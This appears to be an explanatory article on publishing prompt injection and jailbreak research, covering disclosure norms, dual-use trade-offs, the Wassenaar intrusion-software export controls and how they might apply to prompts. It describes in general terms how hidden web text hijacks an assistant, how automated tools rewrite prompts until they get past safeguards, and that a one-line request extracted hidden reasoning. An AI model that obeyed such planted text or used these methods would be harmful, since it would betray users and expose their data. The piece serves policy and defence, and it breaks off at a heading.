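# Publishing prompt injection and jailbreak research: export controls, disclosure norms, filters and platform rules

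## What do researchers publish about prompt injection and jailbreaks, and why is it dual-use?

Prompt injection and jailbreaking are attacks on large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude and behind software agents that read email, browse the web and write code. In both, someone gives the model text that makes it do something its developer or user did not want. Academics, security firms, hobbyists and AI companies look for these attacks and report them in papers, blog posts, talks and datasets. They disagree about how much to publish, because a text that warns a system's defenders can also help its attackers. Export-control law, disclosure norms in software security, the contracts of programmes that pay for reports of flaws, the terms of AI services and the automated filters on those services also affect what they can publish.

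The field is only a few years old. According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2026), the company privately reported the prompt injection vulnerability to OpenAI on 3 May 2022 and made the report public on 22 September. Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, coined the name "prompt injection" that same month. In *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup* (2025), Willison says he didn't discover the attack but named it after SQL injection, an old trick in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them.

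### Who attacks whom

Prompt injection is text that makes an AI system follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or developer. It works because a developer who builds a product on a language model combines their instructions with text from elsewhere, such as a user's question, a web page or an incoming email, and the model receives it all as one stream. David C explained in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, that databases treat commands and data differently, while a language model only predicts the next fragment of text from everything before it.

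Suppose Ana asks her AI assistant to summarise a web page about growing tomatoes. The page's owner has added white text on a white background, asking any AI that reads the page to end its summary by praising a certain brand of watering can. Ana doesn't see this text, but her summary ends with an advertisement. This is indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker puts instructions in material that the assistant reads. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instructions into the system, as when a customer gets a shop's support chatbot to ignore the shop's rules and write limericks.

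The watering can example is harmless, but the same trick played on an assistant with access to Ana's email could make it forward her password resets to a stranger. Injections also appear outside laboratories. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found more than 12,000 of them.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to produce what its safeguards are meant to block. The attacker is normally the user, and the target is the model's own safety training or the filters around it. Any harm falls on the vendor's reputation or on people outside the conversation, such as the target of a cyberattack that the model helped to write. Willison (2024), in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*, considered injection far more serious, because the usual result of a jailbreak was an embarrassing screenshot and he had heard of no real crime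 that depended on one. That judgement is now dated, because models can find and exploit software flaws, and a jailbreak that unlocks this ability is much more useful to a criminal than one that produces offensive text.

Jailbreaks and prompt injections overlap, but neither is a subset of the other. Damianakis and Psounis define a jailbreak by its goal and target, and an injection by its mechanism, which must override someone's trusted instructions. Getting a support bot to recommend a competitor is an injection but not a jailbreak, because the model's safety training doesn't prohibit such recommendations. If a model has no developer instructions to override, coaxing forbidden content out of it is only a jailbreak. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) concludes that an agent can resist jailbreaks and still be vulnerable to direct injection. The difference also affects who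 needs to be warned, because a model's vendor can act on a jailbreak report largely on its own, while an injection technique concerns everyone who has built a product that reads other people's text.

Jailbreaks differ in how much they unlock. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of blocked requests, and *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compares such attacks to master keys, which an attacker can reuse with little adaptation. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with strong safeguards against hacking. The company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) distinguishes universal jailbreaks from narrow ones, which unlock one specific harmful behaviour, and from minor ones, which unlock only something that the safeguards blocked out of caution. People also disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. Shortly after the launch, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken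 the model, and Anthropic replied that it was not a real jailbreak (SecurityWeek, *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*). Readers therefore learn very little from a headline that someone has "jailbroken" a model unless they also know what the model produced.

### How much of a finding goes into print

Research is dual-use when it can serve both to protect systems or people and to harm them. Almost everything in this field qualifies, so the label alone does not distinguish one piece of research from another. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) propose a more useful test in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, the report of an industry and academic consortium that measures how well models resist known jailbreaks. They ask whether information merely documents a weakness or materially reduces the effort, expertise or resources needed to exploit it, which depends on how detailed the information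 is.

| What the author publishes | What a defender gains | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| That a weakness exists | A reason to restrict what the system may do and to press the vendor | A hint about which systems repay an attempt |
| Its general class, such as role-play or hidden text in web pages | A category to test for | A shorter list of ideas to try |
| The method, step by step | Enough to reproduce the finding and look for its cause | Enough to rebuild the attack, given some skill |
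| The code | A test to rerun after every update | Fresh attacks in quantity, with little skill |
| A working attack example | Proof that the flaw is real, and a check on the fix | A ready-made attack for as long as it works |
| A dataset of examples | Material for training and comparing detectors | A stock of attacks to try in turn and to vary |
| The harmful output obtained | Proof that the bypass yields something dangerous | The dangerous content itself, with no attack needed |

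Maple and colleagues stayed near the top of this scale. The eight models they tested gave unsafe answers to 11.08% of plain harmful prompts and 18.65% of prompts with jailbreaks applied. They name role-play among the most effective categories of jailbreak but withhold the prompts, templates and code. The figures can help a company choose a model. The paper also tells attackers that role-play works, but that was already in the literature the team drew on.

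Attack code matters more than any single prompt because it can keep producing new prompts after a vendor has blocked the old ones. *From Models to Services* (2026) describes tools in which one language model keeps rewriting a prompt to get past another, within about twenty queries. A vendor can run such a tool to test each new version of its product, but anyone else can run it too. Researchers make different choices about what to release. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026), on injections that wait for a trigger, offers its attack generator only to vetted researchers who ask. *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* (2026) came with a database of attack features and prompt templates while its authors were still in talks with the vendors.

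Published attack datasets are less alarming than their size suggests, because many of the attacks in them fail. Damianakis and Psounis merged twenty public collections into a freely licensed corpus of 444,498 attack instructions, but among the distinct entries that came from two public competitions, only about 2% had achieved their aim. The datasets' benefit to defenders is also limited. In a November 2025 note, Willison discusses a paper by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, who attacked twelve published defences with methods that adapt to each defence. They broke through most of the twelve more than 90% of the time, although the reported attack success rate for the majority had originally been close to zero. Willison takes this to mean that fixed examples are almost useless for judging a defence. Datasets are still useful for studying how people construct attacks and for training detectors.

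The last row of the table applies mainly to jailbreaks. If a model has explained how to make a weapon, the explanation itself is dangerous, and printing it lets readers get it without a jailbreak. Reviewers still have some reason to want to see part of the output, since a model may stop refusing and still say nothing useful, in which case counting missing refusals would overstate the danger. As a compromise, *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026) cut answers of 500 to 600 words down to two or three steps and removed dimensions and materials from the one about weapons. The output of an injection is more often somebody's private data or an action that nobody asked for, which a researcher can show harmlessly by using a test account.

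Defensive papers carry a weaker form of the same risk. *DoubtProbe* (2026), which proposes a way to block jailbreaks, concedes that explaining clearly where a defence fails may help future attackers reason about it.

Publishing a jailbreak can raise its severity rating. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks that lead to hacking, and one of its four measures is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public technique gets the full score on that measure, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can get zero. But in the same document, Anthropic endorses the long-standing view in software security that responsible public disclosure helps defenders more than attackers. These positions are compatible only if defenders can act on what they learn, and language models differ from most software in that respect.

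### When the description is the attack

Researchers can warn people about an ordinary software flaw without giving attackers a working exploit. They can explain that a program mishandles a certain kind of file and name the affected versions. An attacker still has to write the exploit, which can take skill and days of work.

With language models, that gap can disappear. The attack is often a few sentences of English, and a reader who understands how it works can write another. The account of Ana's tomato page above contains no attack text, but anyone who has read it could quickly put a hidden line on a web page. A case from August 2026 shows how short a working attack can be. Researchers had found a way to recover the hidden reasoning of commercial models. *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”* (Willison, 2026) quotes the request they used on the model that was easiest to attack, which was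 a single line of plain English used with one setting. The vendors had already fixed the vulnerability by then. If they hadn't, the blog post would have released a working attack, whatever Willison intended.

A paper that prints the text of a prompt injection itself contains that injection, so an AI assistant that later summarises the paper may, in principle, follow it.

Researchers disagree about how much detail to publish. *Involuntary In-Context Learning* argues that hiding the method protects little, because anyone who can write a prompt can carry out the attack, while publishing it lets others build defences. *ADVERSA* (2026) describes the successful approaches only by category and withholds the wording, on the ground that precise templates would give attackers practical help without a matching benefit to research. Which view is right depends on how much the exact wording matters. Damianakis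 and Psounis find that successful injections follow a fairly small set of recurring strategies, and they expect that paraphrasing one attack can produce others that use the same strategy. That favours the first view, because withholding the wording protects little once the strategy is known.

Newer models weaken that argument. Willison also reports a public challenge in which some 2,000 people sent 6,000 emails to an assistant running Claude Opus 4.6, trying to make it reveal a secret, and every attempt failed. Many of them must have known the standard strategies. If knowing the general idea is no longer enough for an attack to succeed, then a specific text that works is scarce, and publishing it gives away more than it would have in 2022. Some attacks also still can't be reproduced from a description, such as those that depend on an image the attacker has tuned by computer.

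Jailbreaks and prompt injection also differ from software flaws in how easily they can be fixed. Anthropic notes that software flaws are generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks, and David C doubts that anyone will ever fix prompt injection completely, because a language model makes no inherent distinction between data and instructions. David C also considers filters that block known phrases a weak defense, since an attacker can reword an attack in endless ways. A reworded version of a published example may therefore still work after the vendor has responded to the original.

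### Three positions on disclosure

People in software security have argued about publication for decades, and their terms also apply to prompt injection and jailbreaks. Under non-disclosure, the finder of a flaw tells nobody, or tells the vendor under a promise of silence, hoping that no attacker will find the same flaw. Under full disclosure, the finder publishes everything, typically with working exploit code and sometimes without telling the vendor first. *Disclosure Choices*, from CERT/CC, a Carnegie Mellon University centre that helps finders and vendors deal with each other, gives the case for full disclosure: customers can protect themselves and press the vendor, and other researchers can check the claim.

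Coordinated disclosure lies between them. The finder reports the flaw privately and agrees with the vendor on an embargo, a period of silence that gives the vendor time to prepare a fix. The finder then publishes either a complete report or one that omits the exploit code to slow attackers down. Preamble roughly followed this pattern in 2022, when it reported its discovery privately in May and publicly in September.

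### Research that nobody does

Rules about publication can have a chilling effect, which means that people abandon or hide lawful work because they fear that someone might apply a rule to them. For example, a doctoral student might find a prompt injection flaw in a popular assistant, then read in the terms of service that users must not circumvent safeguards. If she cannot tell whether her tests count, she might change her topic and leave the flaw unreported, even though the company has threatened nobody and its lawyers might well have told her to go ahead.

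Such fear has some basis. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), a joint guide with the US National Security Agency and Japanese, Dutch and British agencies, acknowledges that researchers have faced threats over good-faith work. It urges companies to promise in writing that they will not sue. This makes a chilling effect plausible, but the guide doesn't indicate how large it is.

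The size of the effect is hard to establish because work that never happened leaves no record. CERT/CC similarly notes that data are scarce on what happens when finders keep flaws secret, since those flaws are out of public view. Experiments that the student never ran are even harder to count, because a secret flaw is at least known to its finder. Indirect measures all have defects. Surveys miss people who left the field, and respondents who dislike a rule can say it deterred them even if it didn't. Counts of papers before and after a rule also reflect everything else that changed, and in a field growing this fast the total can rise while the rule still suppresses some work. Cancelled talks and withdrawn papers are firmer evidence, but they come from people willing to complain in public, who are probably the least intimidated.

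Both sides of an argument about a rule can therefore use the absence of research to support their case. Critics can claim that the rule has prevented a lot of research, which nobody can check, and defenders can point out that no one has produced the missing work. Both arguments were available in the dispute over the 2013 export controls on intrusion software, which is code that gets past a device's protections.

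## What did the 2013 export controls on intrusion software cover, and why did researchers object?

The controls came from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods, whose export each state then licenses under its own laws. The group dates from 1996 and had 41 members in 2013, including the United States, Russia, Japan and most of Europe. Members revise the lists by consensus every December. The Arrangement isn't a treaty, and a new entry usually has no legal force until a government writes it into national law. No member can veto another's exports, so one country may license a sale that its neighbour would refuse (Maurer and Diamond, *Data, Interrupted*, 2015).

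Members added surveillance software to the lists because archives of the governments that fell in the Arab uprisings of 2011 showed that Western companies had sold them tools for censorship and spying. The British campaign group Privacy International gives two examples in *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* (2015). A French firm had equipped Muammar Gaddafi's Libya to monitor internet traffic, and the spyware FinFisher had allegedly been used against 77 computers in Bahrain, including those of human rights lawyers, activists and politicians. France backed a control on systems that monitor a whole country's internet traffic, and Britain steered through another on targeted spyware. The members adopted both in December 2013. The first caused little trouble because US officials expected it to cover only five or six systems. The dispute was over the second, which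 covered "intrusion software".

### What counts as intrusion software

A program meets the definition only if someone has "specially designed or modified" it to hide from a device's monitoring tools, such as antivirus software and firewalls, or to defeat its protective countermeasures, such as sandboxing, which confines a program to a sealed-off part of the machine. It must also either take or change data, or make another program depart from its normal course and run instructions from outside. Phones and smart meters count as devices.

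The drafters exempted debuggers, reverse-engineering tools, hypervisors (which run several virtual computers on one machine), copy-protection software and programs for tracking lost equipment.

Spyware on a lawyer's phone fits this definition because it hides from antivirus software and copies her messages. But the definition applies whether or not the device's owner has agreed. When a company hires experts to test its network by breaking in, they need software with the same features as a secret police force's spyware.

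Even a harmless demonstration can qualify as intrusion software. Researchers often prove that a flaw is real by making the vulnerable program open the Windows calculator. Sergey Bratus (2015), a security researcher at Dartmouth College, pointed out in a letter to the US government that the program is then running an outside instruction on an abnormal execution path. Ruohonen and Kimppa (2019), in *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again*, doubt that anyone can define "externally provided instructions". Their example is SQL injection, in which nothing clear separates the attacker's commands from other commands that arrive from outside.

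### The list left out the software it defined

The members defined intrusion software but controlled the products and knowledge around it, not the software itself. The US Commerce Department's head of export controls told Congress that controlling the software might have made anyone with an infected computer an exporter without their knowledge, for example if they forwarded an infected email to someone abroad (Wolf, 2016, *Statement of Kevin J. Wolf*).

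| Item | Example | On the 2013 list? |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion software itself | Spyware on a phone, or an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a flaw | No |
| Systems and software for generating, operating, delivering or communicating with it | The console from which a police agency runs its spyware | Yes |
| Technology for developing it | Unpublished know-how for making an exploit work reliably | Yes |
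| Mass-market software, anything in the public domain, and basic scientific research | A free tool that anyone can download, or a published paper | No, under general exemptions |

"Technology" here means technical information, so a researcher could send an exploit abroad without a licence but might need one to explain how to write it. This part of the text worried researchers most, and it was easy to misread. Exploits themselves were not on the list, but Help Net Security's *Pwn2Own 2015* reports that the organisers of Pwn2Own, a hacking contest in Vancouver, warned entrants before the March 2015 round that exploits were "export controlled items" and advised them to consult lawyers.

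### The American proposal of May 2015

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally turns Wassenaar changes straight into a final rule. This time, according to Wolf, officials feared that the technology entry might harm American cyber defence, including the government's own. On 20 May 2015 BIS therefore published a proposal instead and gave the public two months to comment.

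*Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015), a rule proposed in the Federal Register, would have required exporters to get a licence to send the controlled items anywhere except Canada. It would have removed nearly all licence exceptions, keeping only some for exports to or on behalf of the US government. Mass-market software would have lost its exemption, and companies would have had none for sending tools to their own foreign offices. BIS could also have demanded parts of a product's source code.

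BIS promised to review exports to some recipients favourably, such as many foreign subsidiaries of American companies and the governments of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. But it would by default refuse licences for anything that had or supported "rootkit or zero-day exploit capabilities". BIS defined neither term, but a rootkit typically hides an intruder's presence on a machine, and a zero-day exploit usually targets a flaw that the vendor doesn't yet know about.

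Much of the alarm came from two sentences in which BIS explained the rule. In one, BIS listed products for penetration testing (authorised break-ins) among the controlled tools. In the other, it wrote that controlled technology "includes proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers". The rule would also have covered sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States, which American law treats as a "deemed export". BIS offered no exception for this either.

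American export rules already excluded published information and fundamental research, so the digital rights group EFF (2015) overstated the problem when it wrote that the proposal lacked Wassenaar's exceptions for public and academic material. EFF acknowledged this two months later in the joint *Comments to the U.S. Department of Commerce* (2015), which it filed with the computer scientist Collin Anderson, Human Rights Watch and three other groups. The proposal did, however, drop the mass-market exemption.

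### Explaining an unpatched flaw

After the proposal, BIS published answers to frequently asked questions (FAQ). Bratus's letter reproduces many of these answers, which readers can use to work through a case.

Suppose Maya, a researcher in Boston, finds an unpatched flaw in a water pump controller made by a Dutch company. She does not need a licence to study the controller or to write an exploit for it. She also does not need one to send the company the exploit and an explanation of the flaw and its cause, even if nobody ever publishes them.

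The company's engineers then ask how she got the exploit to work every time, despite the controller's memory protections. For BIS, controlled technology included information on how to make an exploit "reliably and predictably" defeat protections, so her answer might need a licence. If she gives it on the understanding that it will become public after the fix, the rule doesn't apply and she can answer at once. But if the company wants it kept secret permanently, because many waterworks can't update their pumps, she may have to apply for a licence and wait. Iván Arce, co-founder of a security company, told Bratus that licensing could cause delays of days or several weeks.

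Maya also has a doctoral student from Brazil. Explaining the same unpublished technique to him in her laboratory would be a deemed export. She would need no licence to explain all of it at an open conference, even though criminals could attend.

Export rules sensibly exempt published material, since people abroad can read it anyway. But the exemption would have made it harder to explain a software flaw to the vendor in permanent confidence than to publish it. Coordinated disclosure that ended in full publication would mostly have been exempt.

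### Objections from researchers and Congress

Bratus thought BIS had misunderstood how researchers work. The FAQ protected the exchange of exploits and malware samples, but researchers also need to tell each other why an exploit works and how to find others like it. A vendor who receives only the exploit has to rediscover this, and may write a patch that stops that one exploit but leaves the larger flaw in place. BIS had said that information about a flaw's causes would stay free of controls. Bratus replied that a detailed account of the causes enables someone to exploit the flaw.

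He also said the rule could turn conversations with his graduate students, many of whom were foreign, into deemed exports. His group studied the security of "smart grid" devices under non-disclosure agreements, which it needed to get access to the devices, and these agreements kept some of its findings out of the exemption for published work.

Bratus argued that the controls' wording also fit defensive tools such as malware sandboxes, which run captured malware in isolation so that analysts can watch what it does. A sandbox is therefore "specially designed" to communicate with intrusion software, he argued, just like a spyware console. He blamed the Wassenaar text itself. He and three colleagues had already proposed different wording in October 2014, in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items*.

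A BIS official said the rule would cover software that helps develop zero-day exploits for sale, but not vulnerability research. Researchers use the same tools for both, and EFF argued that the only difference between an academic demonstration and a zero-day exploit for sale is the price tag.

Evidence for this view emerged during the comment period, in July 2015, when intruders broke into Hacking Team, an Italian spyware company, and published some 400 gigabytes of its data. Anderson and his co-signatories examined what exploit brokers had sent the company and found that it differed little from an ordinary vulnerability report. They concluded that a technical definition could not separate the two, because the difference lay mainly in the buyer and the contract. They asked BIS to restore the mass-market exemption and to control technology only when it went to governments or served military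 or police purposes. They acknowledged that controlling transfers to governments posed a difficulty, because government emergency response teams also receive vulnerability reports and some may have to pass them on to intelligence agencies.

The security researcher Thomas Dullien made a broader objection in *Adding exploits to Wassenaar was a mistake if you care about security* (2015). He argued that the controls gave governments a way to coerce researchers, which could deter them from publishing even if no government ever used it. His title is inaccurate, since exploits themselves weren't on the list, but the argument also applies to a rule whose limits are unclear.

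Members of Congress took up the complaints. Representatives Michael McCaul, a Republican, and Jim Langevin, a Democrat, wrote to the White House with 125 colleagues. At a joint hearing in January 2016, McCaul suggested sanctions as a more direct way to reach bad actors, and Representative Cedric Richmond relayed the worry that repressive governments would turn to criminal suppliers, who don't apply for licences (U.S. House of Representatives, *Wassenaar*, 2016). These arguments were about what the rule might do, and largely repeated what industry and researchers had told BIS.

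### The case for the controls

Supporters wanted officials to review spyware sales before they happened. A company applying for a licence has to say who will receive its product, and officials can refuse if the buyer is likely to use it against dissidents. Hacking Team's leaked records showed the need for such checks, since its clients included Ethiopia, Saudi Arabia, Sudan and Uzbekistan. Anderson and his co-signatories criticised the American draft but believed that a narrow control could curb such sales and make the industry more transparent. They conceded that it wouldn't stop vendors in countries outside Wassenaar, but thought that products from member countries were often more sophisticated.

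There is some evidence that the controls reached the companies they were meant for. European Union countries began applying them in January 2015. The next month, Hacking Team announced that it would ask the Italian government for export authorisation, and German authorities confirmed that they had received applications to export spyware, according to Privacy International. Gamma, the company behind FinFisher, sought licences in Switzerland and then reportedly withdrew its requests. This does not prove that fewer dissidents were spied on, and Maurer and Diamond warn that governments knew little about which companies exported what to whom. They also see Gamma's move as a sign that companies will look for lenient countries.

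Privacy International argued that most of the alarm about research was mistaken. BIS officials had told the group that the controls did not restrict researching, developing or selling exploits. British officials, who had helped to draft the text, said that reporting a vulnerability needed no licence and that Britain did not control zero-day exploits. The wording supports this reading for exploits, which the members deliberately left off the list. It is less reassuring about explanations, because BIS accepted that information sent with a private report might need a licence. Privacy International also criticised the American draft, which it thought lacked strong and clear protections for research.

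The two sides therefore agreed on much of what should remain free of controls, but not on whether researchers could rely on officials' assurances. Britain later published non-binding guidance on intrusion software, and its export authority advised exporters to take legal advice, according to iTnews' *Infosec pros hit back over new UK software export controls*. Large companies can afford that advice more easily than students can.

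The US State Department blamed the draft US rule more than the Wassenaar text. Van Diepen (2016, *Statement of Vann H. Van Diepen*) conceded that the draft had "missed the mark", but told Congress that most other Wassenaar members had applied the control for over a year "without apparent controversy".

### Documented effects on research

BIS never put its proposal into force, so the harm critics predicted from it was never tested. The two best-documented cases weaken Van Diepen's argument because they come from Japan and Britain, where the controls did apply.

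In 2015 HP withdrew from Mobile Pwn2Own, a phone-hacking contest planned for that November in Japan. HP's Zero Day Initiative would normally have bought every flaw demonstrated there and immediately passed the details to the vendors. Jewel Timpe, an HP research manager, told Threatpost that the company saw no easy way to define the transfers and get licences in real time. She called the withdrawal a business and legal risk decision. Dragos Ruiu, the organiser, said HP had spent a million dollars on legal fees, which Timpe would not confirm.

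Ruiu called the contest the "first bona fide research casualty" of the new wording. But in the same message, *PacSec (Tokyo Nov 11-12)* (2015), he announced that it would go ahead without HP and that he would hand the flaws to vendors' representatives in Japan, so nothing had to cross a border. According to Maurer and Diamond, the broker Zerodium offered to buy the contestants' exploits. Unlike HP, Zerodium had no commitment to getting flaws fixed, so HP's withdrawal could have left some flaws with a buyer less likely to get them fixed, though the offer alone doesn't show that any contestant sold.

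The Zero Day Initiative returned to Tokyo in October 2016 under a new owner, Trend Micro, and paid out $215,000, according to eWeek's *At Mobile Pwn2Own, $215K Awarded for Android, iPhone Hacks* (2016). The Wassenaar members had not yet amended the controls, so the existing text didn't make such a contest impossible in Japan, although it had evidently made it risky enough for one large company to stay away.

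In the British case, Grant Willcox, an undergraduate at Northumbria University, left his exploits out of his published dissertation on ways around a Microsoft security tool. According to The Register's *Export control laws force student to censor infosec research* (2015), he did so because the university's ethics reviewers thought publication too risky in case someone used the exploits to attack a company, and because he feared breaking export law. He had considered giving the exploits only to responsible researchers and companies, but believed he would need a licence to send them abroad.

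Under the British government's interpretation of the controls, Willcox probably wouldn't have needed an export licence for the exploits. The controls also exempted anything in the public domain. If he didn't need a licence, he gave up lawful work because he couldn't be sure what the rule covered, which is a chilling effect in the strict sense. The ethics review might have kept the exploits out of the dissertation anyway, but fear of export law also stopped him from sharing them with a few trusted people as a compromise.

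Other examples are weaker. The American company Netragard stopped buying zero-day exploits in 2015 mainly because it discovered that it had sold one to Hacking Team, though it also complained about Wassenaar. Threatpost described Willcox's dissertation as one of the few publicly reported casualties of the controls. None of these cases involved a cancelled talk. The cases show that the controls deterred some people, but there are too few to support the prediction that they would cripple security research.

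The predictions still influenced American policy more than the documented cases did. BIS received 264 comments, almost all of them negative, and Wolf told Congress in January 2016 that it would not adopt the rule as proposed. Nextgov's *Wassenaar Arrangement could get a redo over cyber* (2016) reports that Ann Ganzer of the State Department said at the same hearing that the United States would have negotiated differently if it had known what it had since learned. On 29 February, in *Renegotiation of Wassenaar Arrangement Intrusion Software Controls*, Langevin (2016) welcomed the Obama administration's decision to reopen the controls with the other members. The members agreed on amendments in December 2017.

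## How were those controls narrowed, and would they reach a published attack prompt?

The December 2017 amendments kept the definition of intrusion software and narrowed the controls on related tools and knowledge. BIS's *Information Security Controls* (2021), the rule that brought the amendments into American law, lists three main changes.

The 2013 entry covered software for generating, operating, delivering or communicating with intrusion software. The members removed "operating" and "communicating" and added "command and control", a security term for directing a program planted on someone else's machine, as a police agency does from a spyware console. Bratus had complained that the old wording also fit malware sandboxes. A sandbox observes malware without directing it, so the new wording should exclude it.

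The members also excluded technology exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". Vulnerability disclosure means reporting a vulnerability to, or analysing it with, the people responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix, in order to resolve it. Cyber incident response means exchanging necessary information about an incident with the people responsible for dealing with it. Both definitions depend on who receives the information and why, and neither requires publication.

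The third change exempted software updaters, which also deliver code to other people's machines. The exemption applies if an updater works only with the authorisation of the system's owner or administrator and doesn't install intrusion software or a tool for controlling it.

The exclusion for disclosure helps Maya, the Boston researcher who found a flaw in a Dutch company's pump controller. Under the 2015 proposal, she might have needed a licence to explain privately, without ever publishing, how she had made her exploit reliable. BIS's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022) covers almost exactly her case. She can send the company the exploit and explain how to develop it without a licence, even if she doesn't plan to publish, as long as the purpose is to resolve the vulnerability.

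Officials had already been interpreting the old text leniently. The Wassenaar Arrangement's slides *Changes made to the lists 2012–2016* listed malware samples and bug bounty reports (reports to programmes that pay outsiders for finding flaws) among the items that members did not control. After 2017, researchers could point to the wording of the controls instead of relying on assurances.

The amendments' new exclusion covers only technology, which means explanations and know-how. The tools stayed on the list, and the United States dealt with them separately. The security researcher Katie Moussouris therefore overstated the change when she told CyberScoop that people engaged in disclosure would no longer have to worry about needing a licence to sell or share their tools abroad.

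### License Exception ACE

BIS took almost four years to put the amended controls into American law. It published an interim rule in October 2021, which took effect on 7 March 2022, and published a final version on 26 May 2022. The interim rule drew 12 comments, far fewer than the 2015 proposal.

BIS added the tools and the technology to its control list, then exempted most exports of them through License Exception Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, or ACE. A licence exception lets exporters send a listed item without applying for a licence if they meet certain conditions. For ACE, these depend partly on country groups. Groups E:1 and E:2 contain embargoed countries such as Iran and Cuba. Groups D:1 to D:5 contain countries, including China, that worry the US government for reasons such as national security or weapons proliferation.

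| Recipient | Does ACE allow the export? |
|---|---|
| Anyone in a country in group E:1 or E:2, or a national of one in the United States | No |
| A government end user of a country in groups D:1 to D:5 | No, except for some material about cyber incidents and vulnerabilities for police, courts and national response teams in places such as Israel and Taiwan |
| A private recipient in a country in group D:1 or D:5 | Only for vulnerability disclosure or incident response, or if the recipient is a bank, an insurer, a medical institution or an American company's subsidiary |
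| Anyone else | Yes |

ACE does not apply if exporters know, or have reason to know, that someone will use the item against a computer system without authorisation from its owner or operator. ACE therefore distinguishes a hired tester's tools from those of a secret police force, which the definition of intrusion software does not do.

ACE also covers most deemed exports, so Maya could explain an unpublished technique to her Brazilian student without a licence, unless she had reason to think he would misuse it.

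A "government end user" can be any national, regional or local agency, or a person acting on its behalf. After complaints that the term was vague, BIS added examples in 2022, including utilities and airlines in which a state holds at least 25% of the votes. One company objected that it would have to check bug hunters' government ties before communicating with them, which would discourage cross-border cooperation. In the final rule (Federal Register, 2022), BIS conceded that exporters would sometimes have to check for such ties. It kept the requirement because governments in the D groups could otherwise obtain the tools through other people.

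BIS also refused to widen the definitions of disclosure and incident response. Commenters had pointed out that researchers share information with colleagues who aren't fixing any particular flaw. BIS confirms in its FAQs that the exclusion doesn't cover this routine sharing, but adds that most of it needs no licence anyway. For instance, researchers may describe attackers' tactics or name products they believe to be vulnerable without one. The controls still cover unpublished know-how for developing intrusion software, which worried researchers most in 2015.

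The final rule also closed a loophole. Many penetration-testing tools use encryption, which puts them under older controls that have their own licence exception. An exporter could have avoided ACE's bar on unauthorised use by adding encryption to a tool. Soliman, De and Nadadur (2022), in *Applying Commerce Dept.'s New Cybersecurity Export Rule*, explain that BIS added the same bar to the encryption exception.

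BIS expected the controls to produce 170 extra licence applications a year, at a total cost of $2,520, assuming each took about half an hour at $30 an hour. This leaves out the time spent finding out whether a licence is needed, which for a student or a small company is probably more work than the application itself. A commenter called the figure a gross underestimate, but BIS replied that nobody had supplied a better one.

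The rules have changed little since. eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*, the government's online text of the exception, still had the May 2022 wording in August 2026. Base's *ECCN 4D004*, an unofficial copy of the control list entry for software tools, has the same main wording as the 2021 rule. BIS's definitions now mention model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, but have no entry for prompts, jailbreaks or prompt injection.

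### Published and unpublished material

American export rules don't apply to technology or software that is "published", meaning the public can get it and is free to pass it on. According to eCFR's *Published*, this includes posts on an open website and material handed out at a conference that any interested person can attend. The reader's country and employer don't matter, so an author who publishes doesn't need the ACE license exception.

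The exclusion also lets authors send a manuscript, dataset or algorithm to co-authors, journal reviewers or the organisers of an open conference before publication, provided they intend it to become public if it is accepted. A separate, similar exclusion covers research that its authors intend to publish. But under the Code of Federal Regulations' *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* (2023), that exclusion doesn't cover controlled material that a company gives researchers for the work.

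These exclusions don't cover some private exchanges. Suppose Maya emails an unpublished technique to a friend at another security company, and the friend isn't her co-author or responsible for fixing the flaw. If she has no plan to publish it, neither the publication rule nor the disclosure rule covers the email. The same is true of details she leaves out of a paper for safety and later sends to a few people she trusts.

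A gated release also falls into this gap, because the author gives the material only to people who have been vetted or have asked for access. A researcher who limits access out of caution can therefore face export questions that publishing everything would avoid. The 2015 proposal had the same problem, but it matters much less now because ACE allows most private exchanges. Maya would need to worry mainly if her friend worked in China or for a government in one of the D groups.

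BIS can also make exceptions to the exclusion. For example, it still controls files that a computer-controlled machine can use to make a gun's frame, even after someone posts the files online. BIS would need a new rule to treat attack prompts this way, and such a rule would face constitutional objections.

### Is a prompt software?

BIS's 34 published answers don't mention AI, so applying the definitions to prompt injection and jailbreaks requires interpreting their wording. BIS or a court could interpret it differently.

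To count as intrusion software, a prompt would first have to be software, and it isn't obvious that it is. BIS defines software as a collection of one or more programs fixed in a tangible medium. A program is a sequence of instructions for carrying out a process, in a form that a computer can execute or that can be converted into an executable form.

The hidden line on the tomato page that Ana's assistant read is more plausibly data than a program. The computer executes the model's code, and the line is part of the data that code works on. The argument for calling it a program is that it is an instruction, and an assistant with access to email might convert a similar line into a command that sends a message. But by that reasoning, an email asking an assistant to book a table for two would also be a program, and the drafters are very unlikely to have meant to classify ordinary requests as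 software.

If prompts aren't software, a program that writes them doesn't generate intrusion software, and advice on writing them isn't technology for developing it. The controls would then reach AI attacks only when the attacks include ordinary code, such as a script hidden in a file that an agent runs. The four cases below are harder if BIS takes the view that prompts are software.

### An injection sentence in a paper

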